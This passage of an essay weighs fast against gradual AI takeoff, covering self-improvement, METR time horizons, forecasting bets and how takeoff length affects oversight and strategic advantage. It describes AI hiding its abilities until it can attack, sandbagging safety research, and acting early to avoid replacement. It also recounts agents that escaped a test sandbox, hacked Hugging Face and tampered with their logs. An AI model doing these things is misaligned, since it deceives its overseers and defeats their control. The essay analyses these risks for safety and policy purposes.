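Nobody knows whether r is above 1, and observation may not settle it. Ord's August 2026 paper argues that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will eventually become infinite, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. For example, growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is speeding up, but it would never reach infinity if the pattern continued.

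Even the simpler task of telling whether progress is speeding up takes time. Li and colleagues derived how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see. If each improvement makes software 10% better and e is 0.39, the observer needs about 29 to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. By then software would be 16 times as good, and about two-thirds of the expected time to runaway would have passed. Real observers would do worse, because they see published papers and new models, and often don't know which ideas mattered.

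Experiments might give an earlier answer. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power to see how much it affects what they discover. They also suggested testing whether ideas that work in small models still work in large ones. At the largest scale, this would take as much computing power as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it.

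## Does ability come in one jump or build up step by step?

Even if self-improvement slows down, an AI could still go from human level to superintelligence within a day if one change to its design, or one large training run, made it enormously more capable. Yudkowsky has long thought that minds can improve this way, while Christiano expects people to be using a slightly weaker AI before such a capable one arrives. They have argued over the same few cases from evolution and the history of technology, and language models have since provided a much longer record of how ability grows.

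### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky pointed out to Hanson that chimpanzees are genetically close to humans, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of the same size. Yudkowsky took the gap between what the two species can do as a sign that general intelligence may have a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is in place.

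Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about seven million years ago, which left time for many complex changes, and human abilities may come from a long series of them. Nor can a single final part have made the brain start working, because each earlier version also had to work. Yudkowsky wondered whether the final changes let the brain model or control itself, or simply made people more curious. If it was curiosity, he did not expect AI to make the same jump. He also acknowledged that none of this may apply to AI built by programmers.

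Christiano replied that small changes could have made chimpanzees much better at science and technology, but evolution was not selecting for those abilities. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compared this to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When it opens one, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions. AI companies, by contrast, are always looking for changes that make their products more useful, so they are unlikely to miss such easy gains.

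Yudkowsky answered that evolution did not select humans for science either. It selected them for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the same brain can design a nuclear plant. Some small changes to a mind must therefore improve performance in a huge range of subjects at once, and AI developers might come across one. This is a good argument that such changes exist, but it is weaker evidence about speed, because evolution went through many intermediate species. *Homo erectus* probably had language but no mathematics, and it spread over most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do.

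Culture may explain more of the gap than brains do. People with brains much like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed. Humans got from there to spaceflight because each generation added to what it had learned from the last. On this reading, which is close to Hanson's, the important threshold was being able to learn from others well enough for knowledge to accumulate. Language models already benefit from human culture because they train on human writing, so they can't make that leap again. A believer in foom could answer that millions of copies of an AI might accumulate their own discoveries far faster than human generations did.

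Alexander also compared the pace of evolution with that of AI research. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the time since AI research began in 1955, the seven million years since humans split from chimpanzees correspond to about one year, and the 10,000 years since the first farms to about half a day. He called the comparison forced, and nothing ties the two speeds together. But it shows how much the lesson depends on whether brains or culture set humans apart. Alexander ended up thinking that the chimpanzee case should not carry much weight, which seems right because it is a single event that fits both views.

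### Jumps in past technologies

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. They collected possible cases by brainstorming, asking online and offering a bounty for suggestions. For each case they chose a measure with usable historical data, such as the longest bridge span, and estimated how fast it had been improving. They measured each jump in years of progress at that earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600, had been rising by 2 a year, and reached 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the jump counts as 95 years.

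By 2020, researchers had studied 37 trends. They found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once, on a trend clear enough for the jump to stand out. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

| Event | Year | What jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of buildings |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of messages across the Atlantic |
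| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of messages across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1958 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic |
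| YBCO, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconduction |

Yudkowsky can point to nuclear weapons, which brought a jump in explosive power per unit of weight equal to several thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But Grace's group found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The *Great Eastern* was far larger than any earlier ship and lost money as a passenger liner. These cases fit Christiano's argument that sudden jumps mostly happen on measures that few people are working hard to improve. The telegraph fits it less well, because merchants and governments badly wanted faster news and had been getting it by ship.

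We can't use these counts to estimate how likely a jump in AI is, because the group was looking for jumps and chose many cases that people already suspected were jumps. The counts do show that very large jumps happen, and that they are unusual even among likely candidates. The date of a jump also leaves out the preparation that led to it. The George Washington Bridge broke the record on the day it opened, but New Yorkers could see it being built for four years before that.

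### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind reported on AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with the rules of Go, played randomly at first, and learned only by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger version trained for forty days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the best human players earlier that year.

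Yudkowsky counted this in his favour in an essay published the same month. The new program had a simpler design than its predecessors, and it got stronger when its developers left out all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many centuries. Hanson had expected this sort of accumulated knowledge to stop one project from racing ahead of everyone else.

Hanson answered that Go was one narrow task, so a program that needs few tools to play it is weak evidence about how many tools a mind needs for everything people do. This was a fair reply, and AI did not become general by following AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human examples. Language models got their breadth from human writing. But Yudkowsky was right that a fairly simple learning method could replace much specialised knowledge.

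AlphaGo Zero also shows that a training run can be much shorter than the research behind it. On the rating scale DeepMind used, its Go program of October 2015 scored 3,144 and AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. AlphaGo Zero climbed through that range within one forty-day run, but DeepMind's researchers had spent two years on earlier versions before they had a method that made this possible. Bensinger and colleagues measure progress across versions, and write that within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. If AI improved that fast in every field at once, the takeoff would last about a year. For a takeoff of days, the AI would have to find the next method itself, or a single training run would have to cover most subjects as well as AlphaGo Zero's covered Go.

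### Smooth averages

Language models usually improve with size in a predictable way. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a model's average error in predicting text fell by about 11% for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it. But the curve did not show what a model would be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed many tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. For example, if a model's accuracy on each digit of a sum rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right rises from 3% to 59%.

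METR's time horizon measures progress in a more useful unit, the time a task takes human professionals. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues introduced it in March 2025. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to complete tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. An AI usually attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that estimates the AI's chance of success on a task of any length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

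A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and an AI usually finishes such a task several times faster. An AI with this horizon still can't do everything that a person does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and that AI does worse on messier work. The people METR times are also new to each task, so an employee who knew the project would often be quicker.

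In March 2025, the best AI models had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning they could complete tasks that take a person about that long. That August, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He noted that developers had greatly scaled up training that year without producing any very large jump. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 110 days. Progress has therefore sped up over several years, as expected in a continuous takeoff. At the latest pace, the horizon grows about a hundredfold in two years, but only 0.6% in a day.

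The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as two people's times usually differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

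Equal multiples of the time horizon can also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement could move a model through the first range quickly, which would look like a burst of progress on the chart. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this objection applies less to the recent trend.

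New models also arrive one at a time, so the record moves in steps. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described one of the larger steps. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. At the old rate of one doubling every 210 days, that gain would have taken nearly nine months, so Opus 4.6 was about six months ahead of the trend. METR had few long tasks, and its range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which could mean anything from almost no gain to a model nearly two years ahead of the trend.

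AI Impacts did not count a jump as even moderate unless it equaled at least ten years of progress at the old rate. That is a very high bar for a technology that improves as fast as AI. For AI, that much progress is about seventeen doublings, enough to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that would take a person more than eighty working years. The absence of ten-year jumps is therefore little reassurance about smaller ones. But a one-day foom would need a jump of roughly ten years, and METR's record shows no jump close to that size.

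### What the averages can hide

A horizon averages over tasks on which an AI's success rate varies widely. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When a new model always succeeds at a task that the previous one always failed, people who needed that task done see a sudden change, even if the average hardly moves.

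Ability on long projects can change more sharply. Suppose a project consists of ten separate tasks that would each take a person eight hours, and the project fails if any task fails. Suppose also that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and that an AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon.

| Months from start | Time horizon | Chance of completing one task | Chance of completing all ten |
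|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 14% | Almost zero |
| 11 | 8 hours | 50% | 0.1% |
| 22 | 64 hours | 86% | 21% |
| 32 | 512 hours | 97% | 76% |

For almost two years the AI looks useless for the whole project, and less than a year after that it usually succeeds. Real AIs can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the figures are only an illustration. But Yudkowsky is right that a smooth rise in ability can produce a much steeper rise in results. The steep part here still lasts many months. For it to fit into a day, ability would have to rise hundreds of times as fast as it does now.

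A jump might also come in an ability that the main chart doesn't measure. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America summarised the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Christiano's followers could expect these abilities to improve gradually, as others have, while Yudkowsky's could reply that a score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to its first success.

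Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A measure that mostly covers such subjects could rise smoothly while AI stayed weak at choosing research directions, and could then fail to show a sudden improvement in that skill.

The best candidate for a recent jump in a general measure of ability is Mythos, the Anthropic model with the unexpected hacking ability. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of an overall ability score for Anthropic's models and suspected a substantial jump when Mythos arrived, followed by faster progress as the company used it. A jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone. The chart has so few models that it is hard to tell a jump from a change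 in slope, and either would be much too small for a foom.

### The Olympiad bet

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI could win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano put the chance at at most 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests.

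Someone who was undecided between Yudkowsky and Christiano should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on questions of this kind, because he gave the actual result about twice the probability Christiano did. That is a modest shift, and neither man had thought gold likely. The bet was also a better test of how fast mathematical ability would grow than of whether it would jump. In 2024, DeepMind's systems came within one point of gold, but they took up to three days on some problems, far longer than students get. A year later, the new models worked within the time limit. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but a slightly worse version came first, as he had predicted.

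### From a cow to the Riemann hypothesis

In a 2015 essay about OpenAI, Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is about as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns a function used to estimate how often prime numbers occur, was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

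On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. AI had reached the first of Alexander's two landmarks, but much more gradually.

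| Date | What AI had done |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Come within one point of gold at the Olympiad |
| July 2025 | Reached gold |
| May 2026 | Settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem |
| September 2026 | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow |
| October 2026 | Produced 706 significant results, which OpenAI released at once |
| November 2026 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis |

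AI took sixteen months to get from Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone could follow the intermediate results. It also had a human partner, Alpöge, and *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) credited his "judicious and patient prompting". Ability built up step by step here, rather than jumping from far below human level to superintelligence within a month.

However, the date of the proof was hard to predict despite the visible progress. Häggström called the announcement a huge surprise, even after everything else that had happened in 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous set with million-dollar prizes,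 by the end of the year. Yudkowsky had warned in 2021 that people can find a breakthrough's forerunners in hindsight without having seen it coming. The proof supports him on that point, and a continuous takeoff can likewise catch nearly everyone unprepared.

Yudkowsky saw the proof as a serious warning. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026), he compared it to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level is not weapons-grade, but most of the enrichment work is already done. He expected the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI.

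Part of AI research fits that description, but the judgement tasks in METR's November report do not. A model that can prove almost anything might still be poor at those tasks. Williams suggested that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agreed that the proof suggested very powerful AI would arrive soon, but called it lucky that AI had become superhuman at some kinds of research before it could act independently across the wider world, even though companies were training it for both. This order is evidence against the simplest version of the jump, in which a machine finds the secret of general intelligence and becomes good at everything at once.

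## What one day would change compared with two years

People can learn from weak AI only if it arrives before strong AI and they have time to study it. The length of takeoff limits that time. Yudkowsky said in his post "What I Think, If Not Why" that a two-year foom would be enough for his argument. He and Hanson disagreed in the comments in December 2008 about how much this limit mattered.

### The 2008 exchange

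Hanson wrote that if such an AI became visible after one year, "that might give the world a year to destroy it". Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

His answer makes secrecy part of the case for a slower foom. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson later described Yudkowsky's claim as being about a cheap, unnoticed AI that might become able to take over the world in a weekend. People running a two-year project would have to hide it from employees, suppliers, spies and rivals, which would hardly be necessary if it took only a weekend. The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb out of the newspapers for about three years, but Soviet spies were passing on its secrets well before the first test.

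Readers later discussed the same problem. One asked what the project would do if an insider threatened to go public unless the programmers changed the AI's goals. Another replied that Apple and hedge funds keep secrets, and a third thought most people would dismiss a programmer who said people in a basement were building a superintelligent machine.

luzr, the reader who had predicted that an AI would consist mostly of learned connections, thought a longer foom was less likely to stay local, because a second AI might take off somewhere else in the meantime. luzr admitted that some people would consider this more dangerous, but thought the second AI might also be a defence against the first. luzr also expected a long period, perhaps decades, in which AI helped to improve AI without setting off a runaway. By the end of it, the world would have huge numbers of fast, weaker AIs that could keep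 watch.

Another commenter doubted that a visible AI would alarm anyone, because if people could see what it was doing, it was probably doing something that some of them wanted, such as running the best search engine available. This argument is stronger now, because the companies most likely to start a takeoff sell their AI to the public, and their customers would object to losing it.

AI companies operate publicly but keep much of their work secret. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new AI systems internally first, so they could automate a large part of their research without outsiders knowing. If a company automated its research only two months before reaching superintelligence, the US president might not hear about the automation until superintelligence already existed.

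### A day, two years and ten years

The table compares three lengths of takeoff. It assumes that the clock starts at minimal AGI and that nobody deliberately slows progress down.

| | One day | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do warning signs appear? | Only before the clock starts | Probably, unless the company or the AI hides them | Almost certainly, though people may get used to them |
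| Can developers fix faults in weaker systems? | No | Yes, over about eight rounds of training | Yes, over about forty rounds |
| Can governments act? | Only through rules already in force | Through emergency measures, if they are ready | Through new laws, agencies and treaties |
| Do rivals keep up? | No, even if they are only hours behind | Yes if progress is steady, perhaps not if it speeds up | Probably |
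| Can AI help with safety research? | It can do the work, but people can't check it | Yes, with hurried checking | Yes, with time to test the results |

A one-day takeoff is a less bleak prospect now than it would have been in 2008. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander described a fast takeoff as one that arrives while conventional wisdom still puts transformative AI thirty years away. That can hardly happen now. A one-day takeoff in the late 2020s would follow years of public progress and public worry, although the day itself might begin like any other.

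Two years might also pass with less warning than the table suggests. Alexander described an AI with an IQ of 200 that wants to destroy humanity and thinks it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could do it. If its IQ doubles every six months, its best plan is to seem harmless for a year. Outsiders would see progress slow down, then a sudden disaster. This requires the AI to hide its abilities from its developers during every test, so there might still be some warning, but the example is a reason not to rely on it.

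The figures for rounds of training again assume that each round takes three months. In a one-day takeoff, developers would have to rely on safety methods they had tested only on much weaker systems.

In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, who campaigns for limits on AI, called even five to ten years "a challenging deadline" for governments. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026 that if the United States decided it wanted a pause and approached China, there would be a 15% chance of a well-designed agreement that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. Such talks could fit into two years, but only if they began early.

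The time needed to adapt also depends on the threat. Chan and his colleagues expect computer defences to have some chance of keeping pace with attacks, because AI can speed up both. In a biological attack, AI might design a vaccine as fast as a virus, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to people one by one. A two-year takeoff would leave some time for that work, and for stockpiling protective equipment beforehand.

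Safety research is the one job that AI might speed up as much as it speeds up the danger. Alexander considered the least intelligent AI that could solve the alignment problem, that is, how to give an AI goals that people would accept. This AI might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since a company could run millions of copies, each doing the equivalent of centuries of work. If it comes before any AI that people could no longer stop, it might solve the problem in time.

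In one day, a million AIs working at human speed would do about 2,700 years of research, but people would have no time to find out whether it was any good. Alexander noted that a misaligned AI might deliberately do poor safety research while pretending to try. He also gave a reason for hope. Such an AI would want its successor to share its goals, so it would have to do the research properly and fake only the version it showed to people, which might be easier to catch. People would still need weeks or months to catch it.

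### When a lead becomes decisive

A decisive strategic advantage, the power to overcome all rivals combined, depends on how far behind the rivals are relative to the length of takeoff. Suppose again that ability doubles twenty-four times at a steady pace during takeoff, and that the nearest rival is three months behind.

| Length of takeoff | Ability doubles every | Leader's ability compared with the rival's at the end |
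|---|---|---|
| One day | Hour | 17 million times |
| Two years | Month | 8 times |
| Ten years | 5 months | 1.5 times |

Rivals with far more computers, soldiers or allies might withstand even an eightfold lead. In the one-day case, the leader finishes the transition to superintelligence before its rivals start.

The two-year figure is this low only because the pace is steady. In Christiano's example, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The leader makes three doublings in the first 21 months and the other 21 in the last three. A rival three months behind has therefore made only three doublings when the leader finishes, and the leader is ahead by a factor of about two million. A two-year takeoff that speeds up sharply can leave one project as far ahead as a foom would, although everyone would have had most of two years to prepare.

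A state with a superintelligence may still be unable to defeat a nuclear-armed rival. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani said that nuclear deterrence rests mainly on the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. As long as two countries both have that ability, attacking first would be suicidal. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a state would have to remove it, for example by destroying the whole arsenal before anyone could fire it. Finding and destroying every submarine and mobile launcher takes sensors and weapons that factories would find hard to build in a day. A superintelligence might instead attack the computers that control the weapons, or persuade the people in charge of them.

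Giving rivals more time has risks as well as benefits. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi pointed out that a country about to build superintelligence threatens everyone else's power, even if the AI does exactly what its owners want. He was discussing Mutually Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for states to deter one another from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. The threat works only if states can detect a project in time to act, and two years might be long enough. But two years would also be long enough for a country that expected to lose to start a war. Alexander and Chan's group both take this danger seriously, and a one-day takeoff would largely avoid it.

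### Does the danger depend on foom?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for AI catastrophe again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim, quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. The claim does not specify how quickly AI would reach superintelligence. On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* says that nobody knows whether the next breakthrough will come tomorrow or in ten years, and refers readers to a chapter on how abilities could cascade "with very little warning". The book therefore presents foom as a possibility, but not as a stated condition of its argument.

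Clara Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and treated foom as essential to the book's case. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply on LessWrong, disagreed, finding the book useful precisely because its main arguments did not need foom. Collier answered in the comments that she had chosen the most extreme wording and now thought it inaccurate. She still held that the book's story makes sense only if there is a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it.

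Another commenter explained why foom might be essential after all. If an experimental system becomes able to take over the world before anyone can react, its makers have one chance to get its goals right. If change is gradual, they can release imperfect systems, see what goes wrong and fix it in the next version. Microsoft did this in 2023 after its Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved badly towards users.

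The commenter also doubted there would ever be one decisive system. By analogy, if parents could use genetic engineering to have cleverer and healthier children, and the technique kept improving, the engineered people would gradually gain more of the good jobs, wealth and political power. At some point they would be strong enough to seize control by force, but no one could identify the day when somebody created "the superhuman".

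Those who disagreed said that, however slowly people proceed, some AI will be the first that is able to take over if its goals are wrong. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a very difficult space mission, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions in tests. *Contra Collier on IABIED* supported a long period of practice with weaker AI and recommended going extremely slowly, but did not count that practice as extra attempts at the real problem.

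Both sides have a point. There is a first time in a takeoff of any speed, but the step into the unknown is smaller in a slower one, as the table of leads helps to show. If developers need three months to study a model properly, the newest AI is always about eight times as able as the best one they understand in a steady two-year takeoff, but only one and a half times as able in a ten-year one. Lessons from the studied model are much more likely to carry over in the ten-year takeoff. In a one-day takeoff, they would have to carry over from human level to superintelligence in a single step.

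Alexander's estimates suggest how much this could matter. He thought a really good safety team with plenty of computing power and several years would make catastrophe 20 percentage points less likely than a mediocre team rushed by its company. He also thought there was a 20% chance that the first AIs beyond human control would want to eliminate humanity, given the effort companies were making, and a 50% chance if companies did only what ordinary business incentives encouraged. These are one writer's guesses, but if they are roughly right, a short takeoff makes catastrophe considerably more likely, and a long one still leaves a serious risk.

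A gradual takeoff has its own dangers. One reply to the commenter was that people might hand over control step by step without ever being alarmed enough to stop. Much more of the stock market's value depended on AI than five years earlier, and this dependence had already become an argument against a ban. Another reply was that safe AIs would have to compete with less careful ones, which might be cheaper or more effective. In 2022, Alexander expected a slow takeoff to give people many chances to influence events but to leave nobody in charge of them.

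A decade of slow progress could also end with a one-day jump to superintelligence. Another participant imagined a case in which companies build a data centre with a million AI chips, language models stop improving, and a few years later someone works out how the brain learns. The new method could then run on all that hardware at once and perhaps reach superintelligence within 24 hours. The reply was that developers need time to scale up any new method, as they had with language models. But a long period without a foom doesn't rule out a later one, because companies keep adding computers in the meantime.

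### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a series of hacking tests that each agent was supposed to complete in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the Internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

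This is strong evidence that AI can misbehave visibly long before it is able to take over the world. The agents had no good way to escape the consequences, and people found out. That counts against the idea that the first AI to resist its makers will also be the first that could defeat them. The attempt to alter the records is less reassuring, because a more capable group might have succeeded. Chan and his colleagues add that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee, and that as people do less of the research themselves, they will lose the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems.

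Institutions responded at different speeds. METR published an independent investigation in August, and OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times, California sued the company, alleging that it had endangered the public by building AI without safeguards. That was about four months after the attack, or a sixth of a two-year takeoff, and the lawsuit will take much longer to reach a result.

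Alexander uses "warning shot" for something bigger, a disaster or near-disaster that makes people as afraid of AI as they were of terrorism after 11 September 2001 or of Covid in March 2020. The July attack did not do that. He put a 50% chance on such an event happening before people lose the ability to stop AI. An AI that expects its makers to replace it soon has a reason to act early, even if it will probably fail. But companies may be slow to give AI control of dangerous systems, and then its early failures would be small enough for them to dismiss as ordinary bugs.

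Small warnings can even make people feel safer. In an essay on cognitive biases and global risks, Yudkowsky wrote that when dams stop regular minor floods, people build on the flood plain, and the rare large flood then does so much damage that average yearly damage rises. People who live with regular small floods also mistakenly treat them as the worst that can happen. Someone who has read about a dozen minor AI incidents might likewise conclude that AI incidents are minor.

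Sudden events may get more attention than gradual ones. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *After critical event W happens, they still won't believe you* contrasted the reactions to Sputnik, penicillin and the polio vaccine with those to the slow spread of the Internet, solar power and better crop yields. Someone else replied that the comparison was partly biased, since people think of those sudden events because they made the news. If the pattern is real, a two-year takeoff might provoke a stronger response than a ten-year one, as long as its most alarming events came early enough for people to act on them.

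Chan and his colleagues want governments to prepare before they have proof, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking. Existing rules either don't properly cover how companies use AI in their own research or don't specify what they must report. The group suggests requiring companies to tell governments and outside auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and when their internal AI systems cause incidents. Governments could then agree in advance on measures to take if the figures passed a set threshold. Quarterly reports would give governments about eight chances to notice a two-year takeoff, but in a one-day takeoff they would have to rely on the last report issued before it began.
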